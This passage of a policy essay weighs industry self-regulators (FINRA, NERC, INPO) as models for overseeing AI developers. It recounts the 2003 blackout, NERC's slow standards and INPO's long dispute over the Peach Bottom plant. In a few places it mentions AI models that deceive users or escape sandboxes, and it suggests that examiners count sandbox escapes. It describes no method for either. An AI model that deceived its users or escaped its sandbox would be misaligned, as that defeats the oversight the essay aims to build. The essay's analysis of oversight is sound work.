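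Hadfield and Clark would also use private regulators, for related reasons. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, call the difficulty of quickly turning legal requirements into technical ones a "technical deficit". They warn of a "democratic deficit" as well, because a standard for AI contains value judgments that an industry should not make alone. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he has a stake in the outcome.)

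Frazier's plan would probably produce better cyber and biology tests than one general regulator could. It helps less with models that deceive their users or break out of a sandbox, since no existing agency specializes in either problem. That work would presumably fall to CAISI, whose director resigned in July after about three months in the job. Frazier also concedes that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

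The objection overstates how settled brokerage rules are. FINRA faulted Robinhood for failing to "reasonably supervise" its technology and for having an emergency plan that was "unreasonably limited". Nobody can look up how much supervision is reasonable for a trading app, so FINRA had to use its judgment. The rules also keep changing. FINRA completed more than 30 updates to its rules and guidance in 2025. The NASD began with little more than a duty to promote "just and equitable principles of trade", and worked out what that meant partly by gathering data. In 1943, for instance, it used its right to ask dealers for information to survey their markups, and set a guideline of 5 percent based on the results.

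An AI enforcer could start with developers' conduct and leave the harder judgments about their models until the tests improve. Under Thomas's plan, examiners would audit a developer's practices as well as its models, and they would work separately from the technical staff who design the tests. Many of those practices are as easy to check as a brokerage's complaint file. Examiners could find out whether the company ran the promised evaluations on the model it released, whether it reported every sandbox escape, and whether anyone overruled the safety team, and if so, whether there is a record of why. Robinhood's unreported complaints and unused emergency plan both have close equivalents at an AI company.

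Examining conduct in this way is not enough, because a developer could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model. At some point the enforcer must judge models too. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) suggests starting with voluntary evaluations and learning what works, much as Hassabis does. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, accepts the practical case for a voluntary start. But he told Kahn's newsletter that he wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system, along with independent audits. He is right to insist on the roadmap, because without one companies could keep calling the tests immature for as long as it suited them.

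Even with better tests, an AI body would have fewer past cases to draw on than FINRA, which filed 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024 and looks to similar recent settlements when it sets a penalty. With perhaps a dozen members, the AI body might see only a few serious cases a year, so its vague rules would stay vague for longer. Slow enforcement would also remain a problem. Even though Robinhood settled, its penalty came 15 months after the outage, and by then a frontier developer might have replaced the model. Frazier proposes fixed deadlines for agency review and a statute that specifies whether a developer can keep a model on the market, with temporary safeguards, during an appeal.

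Thomas's idea is closer to how FINRA gets its information. Each developer would name safety officers, and those who sign off on evaluations could need a license from the SRO. An officer who misled an examiner could lose the license, as a broker can lose a registration. An officer who lost their job for refusing to approve an unsafe release could take the license to another developer.

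## How NERC's electricity standards became binding law

NERC, the power grid's self-regulator, had no legal power for almost 40 years. On November 9, 1965, a blackout cut off about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. It started with a badly set protective relay, a device that disconnects a power line when it senses trouble. Congress considered a bill to give a federal agency authority over grid reliability. Utilities preferred to coordinate among themselves, and in 1968 they founded the council that became NERC. It wrote operating policies, and its members promised to follow them.

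That promise was fairly easy to keep while each utility had a regional monopoly and could pass its costs on to customers. In the 1990s federal policy opened the wholesale power market to competition, and a utility that paid to trim trees or train control-room staff might have to compete with one that didn't. Late in the decade an Energy Department task force and a panel convened by NERC both concluded that the rules had to become mandatory. NERC asked Congress for a law, but Congress kept putting the idea into large energy bills that stalled over other subjects.

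### The 2003 blackout

On August 14, 2003, a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). Parts of the United States had no power for two days. The task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

Shortly after 2 p.m. the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed, and the operators did not notice. Between 3:05 and 3:41 three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Just after 4:05 another major line shut down, and within about eight minutes the failure had spread as far as New York and Ontario.

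FirstEnergy broke several of NERC's voluntary rules that afternoon. After losing a major line, an operator was supposed to return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes. FirstEnergy had an hour and did not do it. The company also failed to warn its neighbors, did not use its software for predicting the effects of the next failure, and had not trained its operators well enough for an emergency. The regional coordinator responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy was working from outdated data. The investigators found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron would probably have stopped the blackout from spreading. To do this, FirstEnergy would have had to black out some of its own customers to protect those of other utilities.

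FirstEnergy paid no fine for breaking these rules, because nobody had the authority to impose one. NERC was a private association with no legal power over its members. FERC regulated wholesale prices and access to power lines but had no general authority over reliability. The task force's first demand was that "compliance with reliability rules must be made mandatory with substantial penalties".

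Penalties alone would not have been enough, however. NERC had no detailed standard for keeping trees away from power lines, so letting trees grow into the lines, the most obvious physical cause of the blackout, violated no specific rule. Other policies were vague enough for companies to interpret them differently. The blackout is strong evidence against relying on voluntary rules, but it also shows that a body can write rules for 35 years and still fail to cover a familiar hazard.

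### What Congress changed

Two years after the blackout, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Section 215, which is short enough to serve as a model for an AI statute, lets FERC certify one private organization to write and enforce reliability standards. It requires every user, owner and operator of the high-voltage grid to comply, whether or not they belong to NERC.

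FERC must send a standard it rejects back to NERC. It cannot rewrite the text itself, as the SEC can with FINRA's rules. The law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but forbids it to defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. An AI statute could usefully copy this distinction. Developers' engineers may know best how to test a model for dangerous skills, but they are the wrong people to decide whether a test unfairly burdens a smaller rival. Such burdens are central to Aidan Gomez's complaint about a cartel.

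Congress also limited NERC's reach. NERC can tell companies how to run the existing grid, but it cannot order them to build power plants or transmission lines, and its standards do not cover local distribution.

FERC certified NERC in July 2006. NERC submitted 107 standards, most of them adapted from its voluntary rules, and FERC approved 83 while telling NERC to improve 56 of those. The approved standards became binding in June 2007, nearly two years after the law passed. An AI body would probably take longer, since it would have no comparable set of voluntary rules to adapt.

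### From a draft to a fine

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard. If a committee of industry representatives accepts the request, a team of volunteers writes a draft. Most of them are engineers from the companies that will have to comply. NERC publishes the draft for comment, usually for 45 days, and then holds a ballot.

The voters belong to ten groups, such as transmission owners, generators, large customers, small customers and government bodies. NERC weights the votes so that one large group cannot outvote the others, and a draft needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass. If it fails, the team revises it and tries again. Once a draft passes, NERC's independent trustees vote on whether to adopt it and send it to FERC.

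Low membership weakens the balance among the groups. NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a paper by a task force on speeding up the process, reports that four of the ten groups have never had enough members to reach their full weight. The two customer groups are chronically short of members, and the whole pool of voters shrank by 15 percent between 2017 and 2024. Taking part requires time and expertise, so the participants tend to be the companies with the most at stake. An AI body that gave the public a vote would have the same difficulty finding people to use it.

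NERC leaves most enforcement to six regional entities, which are also private. They audit the companies that run the grid in real time about once every three years, and other companies according to the risk they pose. Auditors look for proof of compliance, such as training records, maintenance logs and recordings of control-room calls. Companies also report their own violations, partly because this can reduce the penalty.

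To set a fine, enforcement staff first rate how much danger a breach of the violated requirement could create and how badly the company fell short of it. These ratings give a range, and staff then adjust the amount for the company's history, its cooperation, the quality of its compliance program and any attempt to hide the problem. The company must also carry out a mitigation plan that sets out how and by when it will fix the violation and prevent another. Minor violations often bring no fine, though the company must still fix them.

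NERC then files a notice of the penalty with FERC. The penalty can take effect on the 31st day, unless FERC steps in or the company asks for a review and FERC suspends the penalty in the meantime. FERC can confirm, change or cancel the penalty. FERC can also investigate and punish a company without waiting for NERC.

The maximum legal penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, under a January 2025 rule in the Federal Register. A single 30-day violation could in theory cost more than $47 million.

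Actual penalties are much smaller, even after a blackout. In February 2008 a Florida Power and Light engineer investigating a faulty switch at a substation near Miami turned off both layers of equipment meant to contain a short circuit, and the switch then short-circuited. This knocked out 22 transmission lines and cut off 3,650 megawatts of demand, about 6 percent of what the 2003 blackout had affected. FERC and NERC investigated together, and in October 2009 the company settled for $25 million without admitting a violation. FirstEnergy had paid nothing for its failure in the 2003 blackout. Florida Power and Light paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and agreed to spend the other $5 million on making its system more reliable.

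The Florida case was unusual because FERC took part from the beginning. A 2019 case followed the ordinary route. NERC filed notice of a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its cyber and physical security standards, or about $79,000 per violation. It did not name the company, which reporters identified as Duke Energy. The company agreed to the penalty and to reorganize how it managed security, and FERC let the settlement stand. NERC punished weak safeguards before anyone had exploited them to cause an outage, which is what an enforcer overseeing AI developers would most need to do.

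### How long a standard takes

NERC's task force says the existing process has dealt with "trees, training, and tools", three of the main failures in 2003. NERC is judging its own work, but the claim is plausible because these problems are stable and engineers understand them well. NERC's process has handled new risks less well.

| Standard | Starting point | NERC filed it | FERC approved it | Binding |
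|---|---|---|---|---|
| First winter rules for power plants | Texas and Southwest outages, February 2011 | June 2021 | August 2021 | April 2023 |
| Models of solar, wind and battery plants | FERC order, October 2023 | November 2025 | February 2026 | In stages, by 2030 |
| Security rules for virtual computers | Drafting project, 2016 | July 2024 | 2026 | April 2028 |
| First data-center rules | Virginia incident, July 2024 | November 2026 | Pending | Not yet |

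The winter rules are the most damaging example. After cold weather shut down power plants across Texas and the Southwest in February 2011, FERC and NERC staff recommended that owners prepare their plants for winter. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. In February 2021, cold weather shut down plants again. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths.

FERC approved the first mandatory winter standards that August but gave companies until April 2023 to comply. Another storm hit in December 2022, before the deadline, and at its worst about 90,500 megawatts of generation was unexpectedly out of service. FERC approved two more standards in February 2024 (Troutman Energy Report, *NERC News*), more than two years after the official report on the Texas disaster. NERC was still revising its standard for generators in 2025, when FERC gave it extra time to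 file a new version (NERC, *FERC Orders/Rules 2025*, 2025).

Part of the trouble was that the industry ballot let companies delay standards they would have to pay for, even after FERC had ordered them. In 2024, industry voters failed to agree on FERC-ordered winter rules for generators and on rules to keep solar and wind plants connected during grid disturbances. NERC's board finished the standards under a special power it had held for more than a decade but never used.

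The security rules for virtual computers, which let one physical machine do the work of several, show a different kind of delay. Businesses elsewhere had routinely used the technology for years before NERC started drafting the rules. NERC asked for approval in July 2024, and the rules will bind companies from April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). Henry, who works at Texas RE, one of the regional enforcers, acknowledges "historical challenges keeping up with cybersecurity and technology" in *Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Task Force*.

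NERC has tried to speed up its standards process, but changes it made in 2023 saved only a modest amount of time, according to its task force. One proposal had the opposite effect, sending more requests into the longer comment procedure than before. In February 2026 the board accepted a broader plan that includes simpler ballots and faster routes for urgent standards. Mitchell (2026), in *NERC’s MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation*, reports that in June NERC was still collecting comments on the necessary rule changes.

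### Data centers

AI data centers are NERC's latest challenge. When the voltage on the grid dips, a data center may switch to its own backup power to protect its computers. If many do so at once, the grid suddenly has far more electricity than it needs, which can destabilize it as badly as a shortage. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-center demand in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid this way within seconds.

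NERC set up a task force the next month. It spent 2025 on studies and workshops, and in September it issued an alert with recommended practices. In its follow-up alert of May 4, 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, NERC reported that the replies showed companies generally lacked sufficient processes for handling these loads.

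The May alert was at NERC's highest level and listed seven "essential actions". Companies had one week to acknowledge it and three months to answer 33 questions. They did not have to carry out the actions and, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), faced no penalty for ignoring them. The alert went to utilities and grid operators rather than data centers, which were not yet under NERC's authority. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* adds that data-center operators typically did not have to share data about sharp swings in their power use.

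On July 16 FERC ordered NERC to file binding standards by December 31. NERC had already planned to file by then, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines" (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). Six days later data centers in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid again. The loss was 3.8 gigawatts, more than twice as much as in 2024 and the largest such event in the history of PJM, the regional grid operator (Howland, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, 2026).

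NERC then moved faster than it usually does. Drafting began in May, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), and the draft passed its final industry ballot by mid-October. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, ahead of the deadline. Walton (2026) explains in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the draft rules would cover computing sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to the grid at 100 kilovolts or more. That would probably include large sites that Google and Meta run themselves. Some frontier developers may therefore come under a supervised SRO for their electricity use before any such body oversees their models.

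### Whether this pace would suit AI

Google argues in its white paper that frontier AI "is moving too fast for traditional bureaucracy" and offers NERC as its first example of a better approach. NERC is a poor example of speed. Even its data-center rules, its best recent performance, reached FERC 28 months after the first Virginia incident and are still not binding. By comparison, Hassabis wants his standards body to revise its tests about every three months.

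An AI body would avoid some of NERC's delay. Power companies may need years to install equipment at thousands of sites, while a developer could run a new test on its next model within weeks. An AI body would also have far fewer companies to consult. But a small membership would make an industry vote more dangerous. If six developers each had one vote and a rule needed two-thirds, any three could block it.

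A better design would use a slow process like NERC's only for duties that rarely change, such as testing a model before release and reporting serious failures. The body's own staff would write and update the tests, and the supervisor could reverse a change afterward, as the SEC can with minor changes to FINRA's rules. The board would need to have, from the first day, the power to adopt a standard without the members' consent, and to be willing to use it sooner than NERC's board was.

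The supervisor would also need to set deadlines, which requires expertise of its own. FERC's data-center order was useful, but it mostly turned NERC's existing plan into an obligation. An AI supervisor might have to set a deadline when the industry has no plan.

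## How INPO disciplines nuclear operators without legal power

INPO has no legal power over nuclear operators, yet every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member continuously and lets its inspectors in. If inspection and embarrassment could replace fines, an AI enforcement body could start work long before Congress passed a law. INPO's history gives some support to the idea that they can, but its best-documented fight, over the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, suggests that they can't replace fines entirely.

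### What the Three Mile Island commission asked for

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* called for strict standards from a new federal regulator, but warned the industry that meeting them would not guarantee safety. It said the industry also had to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

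The commission wanted the industry to write standards for management and operating procedures and to arrange independent evaluations against them. It also wanted someone to collect and study operating experience from every plant, pass on the lessons quickly, and set realistic deadlines for the resulting changes. Utilities were already setting up INPO, which the commission named as one body that could do this work, and it was founded that December.

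The commission also recommended that state agencies setting electricity prices consider the cost of safety improvements, because a utility that could not recover the cost might delay the work. No agency sets AI developers' prices to cover such costs, so an AI body that relied on persuasion would be asking its members to spend money they might not recover.

INPO describes its current work in a chapter it wrote for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). INPO has a budget of about $110 million, mostly from members' dues, and about 375 staff, including employees on loan from utilities. The NRC checks whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO judges it against standards that often go further. If INPO learns that an operator has broken a federal rule and not reported it, INPO makes sure the NRC finds out.

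### A plant evaluation, step by step

The national commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. The commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes an inspection team of about 20 people. A third were permanent INPO inspectors, and another third were utility employees on loan for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not be employees of the company that ran the plant.

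The team spent two weeks studying data the plant had sent in advance, then two weeks on site. Writing the report took about another week, and reviewing it with INPO's president could take one more.

On site, the inspectors mostly watch people work. They follow maintenance jobs and shift changes, and they put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. During a visit to Peach Bottom in December 1985, an evaluator heard an operator tell his replacement over the phone that he would have to come up for the handover because INPO was there. The operator then admitted that they normally did it in the locker room. The evaluator learned of this bad habit only because the operator was honest about it. Any announced visit is limited because people behave better when inspectors are watching.

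The team then groups its notes into findings, each with a recommendation. At Peach Bottom, for example, evaluators saw that some operators did not routinely check equipment for unusual heat or vibration, and recommended that a supervisor regularly watch and coach them. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive in person at an exit meeting, where it can also share impressions left out of the written report. The plant must say what it will do about each problem, and INPO follows up on its next visit.

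INPO also gives the plant an overall rating from 1, the best, to 5. When the Oil Spill Commission looked at the system, about 40 percent of sites had a 1, between 40 and 50 percent had a 2, and the rest had a 3 or a 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

Chief executives learn each other's ratings at INPO's annual conference, usually in November. INPO's president takes them into a private room, without their staff, and reveals the rating of every site in the country. An executive whose plant has a 4 must explain it on the spot.

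INPO made its visits more flexible in 2021. It now alternates between full reviews and smaller visits. The full reviews also count as reviews for WANO, its international counterpart. The smaller visits start with a team of four, and INPO adds people if the plant is weak. Between visits, INPO staff monitor each plant's data and send its leaders a summary twice a quarter. This saves effort at good plants, but INPO depends more on data to notice when a good plant starts to get worse.

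Much of this method would work for AI developers. An inspector who sat in while a company decided whether to release a model would learn things that aren't in any document. Peer visits would be harder to arrange, because the peers would work for direct competitors. INPO expects its members not to use what they learn for competitive advantage, but utilities in different regions, such as Ohio and Florida, had little to gain from each other's secrets.

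### Pressure from peers, directors and insurers

*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the main scholarly account of why operators listen to INPO. Rees conducted well over a hundred interviews and concluded that INPO was a powerful force for change in an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. He calls the system "communitarian regulation". Nuclear executives form a small community with common standards, and an executive who runs a bad plant has let the others down. They care because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all, which makes each company a hostage of the rest.

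It is a little hard to believe the Oil Spill Commission's claim that the private meeting of chief executives is not meant to shame anyone. An executive who has to explain a rating of 4 to the heads of 25 other utilities will surely feel some shame, and the meeting would be much less useful if they didn't.

When embarrassment fails, INPO has a written escalation policy. INPO's chief executive first takes the problem to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the company's board. INPO can also call the company before INPO's own board. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership, but the company would still have its federal license and could legally keep running its reactors.

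INPO's role in training gives it something closer to legal power. A separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board uses INPO's evaluations to review each plant's training programs every six years, and it can put a program on probation or withdraw its accreditation. Federal rules require operators to train their staff, and the NRC accepts the board's standards as satisfying those rules. An operator that lost its accreditation would probably have to show the NRC in some other way that its staff were competent.

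INPO's evaluations can also affect an operator's insurance costs. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual insurer, owned by the operators it covers. Members have told INPO to send NEIL their evaluation reports, which NEIL reviews for problems that could affect a plant's insurability. Jim Ellis, then INPO's president, told the oil spill inquiry in 2010 that NEIL considered a plant's numerical rating when setting its insurance costs, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Neither Ellis nor INPO's later account gives a dollar figure for the difference, so nobody outside the industry can tell whether a bad rating costs a utility a significant amount of money.

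Ellis also testified that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed specific safety problems. INPO had no power to order either step, and it did not bring about a shutdown at Peach Bottom.

### Peach Bottom

INPO normally keeps its evaluations private, but its dealings with Philadelphia Electric, which ran two reactors at Peach Bottom, are unusually well documented. In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a 12-page letter to a committee of the company's directors and attached years of earlier warnings. Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded the letter and attachments to the NRC (Austin 1988).

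The warnings began after an evaluation in December 1984. INPO told Austin and the chief executive, James Everett, that performance was declining and that managers showed a "pervasive unwillingness" to correct their staff. Plant managers believed their superiors might overrule them if they enforced high standards.

INPO came back a year later, sooner than usual, and recorded 431 deficiencies, of which 141 involved how people did their jobs. It gave Peach Bottom a 5, the lowest rating. Of the 44 plants INPO had evaluated since its previous visit, only three others were rated that low. At the exit meeting in January 1986, the company's managers successfully challenged four or five of the findings, and the discussion stayed on those. Pate wrote to Everett afterward that even if a fifth of the findings were wrong, the plant would still have far more problems than most. Everett answered that Pate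 had misread the company's response, and promised not to rest until INPO rated Peach Bottom among the best.

Peach Bottom ran for more than a year after receiving an INPO rating of 5, although the Oil Spill Commission later wrote that this rating triggers a shutdown.

In March 1986, operators at Peach Bottom mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO had written to its members about this kind of mistake in December 1983 and later sent a formal report. Peach Bottom's training coordinator put the report on the operators' required reading list, but the operations engineer took it off. INPO's reviewer did not think that poor training was a major cause of the incident. The next month, a follow-up team watched a technical adviser walk up behind the operator of a running reactor and kick him behind the knee, buckling his legs. The supervisors in the room said nothing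 to the adviser.

The NRC was also making no progress. In its own assessment in June 1986, it criticized management's "defensive attitude". Its top staff official wrote to Everett, and in November its chairman met him privately. So for most of that year the NRC, which could close the plant, was using much the same methods as INPO. Philadelphia Electric responded to both with improvement plans, and after an evaluation in October INPO raised the plant's rating to a 4.

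Less than five months after INPO told Philadelphia Electric about the better rating, the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. The NRC learned of the problem from engineers whom the company had hired from General Electric to make its control rooms more professional. They had first complained to the company's managers, without success. INPO's teams had seen horseplay and weak supervision on several visits, but unlike the engineers, they were not there on ordinary nights.

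After the shutdown order of March 31, 1987, Everett asked INPO for help. INPO assembled a panel of one of its own staff and four managers from other utilities. But in August the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly reviewing it with the panel. The plan put most of the blame on the plant and its operators, and it required the operators to undergo psychological assessments. Pate thought the operators could reasonably ask why nobody would assess the managers.

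On August 28 Pate briefed a committee of the company's directors, at their request. His chronology lists no earlier time when INPO took its complaints past the executives to the board. He told the directors that the company's basic approach to running its reactors had not changed and probably would not. In September INPO evaluated the idle plant and gave it another 5. When the team presented its results in October, Everett asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

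Philadelphia Electric also resisted showing INPO the records of its internal investigation. Pate got access in December after a long phone call. The records were a stack of interviews about seven inches thick. Witnesses described a control room where everyone was asleep, video games on the computers, and rubber-band fights among licensed operators.

In his letter of January 11, 1988, Pate called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he blamed headquarters for it. The company had removed or disciplined operators, supervisors and the plant manager but, as far as Pate could tell, nobody at headquarters. He asked the company to give copies of the letter to every director, the utilities that owned shares of the plant, senior NRC officials and NEIL. Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues".

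Austin left within weeks. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group, says he resigned on February 3, after INPO's criticism had become public, while the company called it a retirement. On March 7 the board elected an outsider to replace him, Joseph Paquette, who had left Philadelphia Electric two years earlier. A press release that Paquette (1988) sent to the NRC announced that Everett would also retire as chief executive in April but stay on the board. That month Paquette told regulators that the shutdown order had been necessary, according to the NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988).

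### What moved the board

INPO warned Philadelphia Electric's executives for more than two years before the shutdown and gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating, but this did not change how they ran it. The insurance arrangement does not seem to have helped much either. The insurer, NEIL, made access to INPO's reports a condition of coverage, and the company agreed in November 1984, so NEIL was entitled to see the first rating of 5 and the warnings that followed.

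The shutdown made delay very expensive. By the time the NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, the closure had cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. That included replacement power, changes to the plant and the company's share of a $1.25 million fine. The fine was the largest in the NRC's history, but it equaled only about 0.5% of the total. Losing the use of the reactors was a much larger penalty than the fine, and only the government could impose it.

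But nine months after the shutdown order, Everett and Austin still ran the company and were preparing to restart the plant. INPO contributed by telling the directors in detail, from long experience of other plants, that their own executives were the problem. Pate also asked the company to send the letter to the co-owners, the insurer and the regulator, which made it hard for the board to hide.

The timing suggests that the letter mattered but does not prove that it caused the departures. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, had told Everett and Austin at a public meeting in September that he needed to see results. A trade newsletter reported at the time that some observers wondered whether he wanted them to lose their jobs. The directors were therefore hearing similar complaints from INPO and the NRC, and the NRC controlled when their reactors could run again.

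The regulator and INPO targeted somewhat different people. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, recommended action against both the company and individual members of the shift crews. Pate had warned that operators already felt like scapegoats. INPO's inspectors may be better placed than government lawyers to judge when bad conduct on the night shift started at headquarters, because some INPO staff have run plants themselves.

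An AI body without legal powers could fairly easily copy Pate's letter by sending its inspection findings directly to the independent board committees planned under the Accord. It should do so sooner than INPO did. If directors had seen the first rating of 5 in January 1986, along with the reasons for it, they might have acted before any operators fell asleep on duty.

### Better plants, and how much credit INPO deserves

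US reactors now run far better than they did when INPO began. Ellis testified in 2010 that a typical reactor produced about 91 percent of the electricity it could produce in a year at full power, up from about 63 percent in the 1980s. Automatic shutdowns, which occur when safety systems detect a problem, fell from about seven a year at the average reactor to none. Workers' routine radiation exposure fell to about a sixth of its earlier level.

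Most of those gains have lasted. INPO reports that at the end of 2024 the median plant was available to produce more than 93 percent of its maximum output, excluding losses beyond the plant's control. In its assessments for 2025, the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). But sudden shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO says its goal of halving the number of consequential events from their 2021 level is "proving to be challenging".

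INPO probably deserves a real share of the credit, but nobody can say how large. Every US operator has been a member from the start, so there are no American plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its oversight after Three Mile Island, and owners had a commercial reason to improve because a reactor earns money only while it runs. That reason grew stronger where competition meant utilities could no longer count on customers to cover the cost of an idle plant.

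Closures may have improved the averages too. The Oil Spill Commission counted 104 operating reactors, and there are now 95, even though two new ones have opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. If owners tended to close their weakest reactors first, average performance would have risen even if the remaining reactors had not improved.

Jeff Place of INPO said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that "the utility teams deserve the bulk of the credit". He listed INPO, NEIL, the industry's research institute and its trade association as parts of the system that supports those teams.

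High output is also an imperfect measure of safety. A plant can produce a lot of electricity because its managers have put off a repair, as happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where a reactor kept running while acid ate into its steel lid. The fall in automatic shutdowns is better evidence, since each shutdown means something went wrong, but it is still weak evidence about rare and severe accidents.

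An AI body will have the same trouble proving that it works unless it collects figures before its inspections start. It could ask each developer for a count of past sandbox escapes, skipped evaluations and overruled safety objections, and repeat the count every year using the same definitions. If some developers joined later than others, it would also have a comparison group, which INPO never had.

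## The government backstop behind an industry enforcer

A backstop is the government's power to step in when an industry body fails, and to overrule or replace it. Even the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which answers to no agency, benefits from having a government regulator that can shut plants down. Philadelphia Electric changed its leadership only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had closed its Peach Bottom plant.

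The term "government backstop" covers four powers, and an agency may have only some of them. It may be able to approve or reject the industry body's rules, rewrite them, punish firms directly, or punish or replace the body itself.

| Power | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC | NRC beside INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewrite rules | Yes | No, but it can order NERC to propose a standard | No |
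| Punish firms directly | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it can close a reactor |
| Punish or replace the body | Yes, from censure to revoking its registration | Yes, it can enforce its orders against NERC and consider withdrawing its certification | No, but it could stop accepting the industry's training accreditation |

Approval is the weakest of the four, because the agency has nothing to reject if the industry body writes no rules. FERC can at least demand a proposal. Thomas says that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate. That is slightly too strong, since section 215 lets FERC enforce its orders by taking action against NERC.

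Thomas would give an AI supervisor the powers of both the SEC and FERC. The supervisor could request a rule on a specific topic by a legal deadline, and impose its own rule if the industry body failed to respond adequately. A supervisor with this much power might try to draft every rule itself. Thomas would therefore limit its edits to subjects listed in the statute and require public comment on its requests, a reasoned basis for its actions and court review of disputes.

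The government's power to replace the industry body is the hardest to use, though it sounds the most frightening. If the SEC revoked FINRA's registration, more than 3,000 brokerages would lose their main day-to-day regulator. Smaller penalties are a more believable threat. In 1996, for example, the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, over the Nasdaq scandal, and the NASD agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement.

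### Why an industry body enforces too little

William O. Douglas's "shotgun behind the door", the threat of government intervention, was supposed to work without being used. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) presents a mathematical model of how that could happen.

In the model, a customer hires an agent, such as a broker, to make an investment but cannot directly see how it turned out. A dishonest broker could report a poor result and keep the difference. The threat of punishment is a cheap way to prevent this, but it works only if someone is likely to investigate. Otherwise the customer must pay the broker a large bonus for reporting a good result, so that lying isn't worth it.

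The SRO decides how often to investigate brokers. When investigations are rare, customers have to offer brokers bigger bonuses to keep them honest. Because brokers earn more this way, an SRO that serves them will investigate less often than customers would like, even if nobody is corrupt. The main limit on the SRO is that some customers will take their money elsewhere if the bonuses get too large.

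The model then adds a government that sees how often the SRO investigates and can carry out further investigations. These cost more than the SRO's because the government has less information, and customers bear the cost. Some of them leave, which hurts the brokers. The SRO can avoid this by investigating exactly as often as the government would on its own, since the government then has no reason to investigate further.

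Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, turned the model into a game. Its baseline payoffs are a useful example, though the points are arbitrary and don't describe any real industry. The SRO can investigate 0, 32 or 67 percent of suspicious reports.

| SRO investigates | Points if the government never acts | Government's best response | Points after that response |
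|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Members 10, customers 1 | Investigate 67% | Members 8, customers 6 |
| 32% | Members 17, customers 7 | Investigate another 32% | Members 10, customers 9 |
| 67% | Members 11, customers 13 | Do nothing | Members 11, customers 13 |

Without a government, the SRO chooses 32 percent because that gives its members 17 points. With a government, 32 percent would give them only 10, so the SRO chooses 67 percent, which gives them 11. The customers' payoff rises from 7 to 13, and the government doesn't investigate anyone.

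Van Koten and Ortmann had people play the SRO and the government, and they report that the model's predictions held. The player acting as the government could always investigate, at a known cost, so the experiment supports the logic of a credible threat but does not show that real agencies make credible threats.

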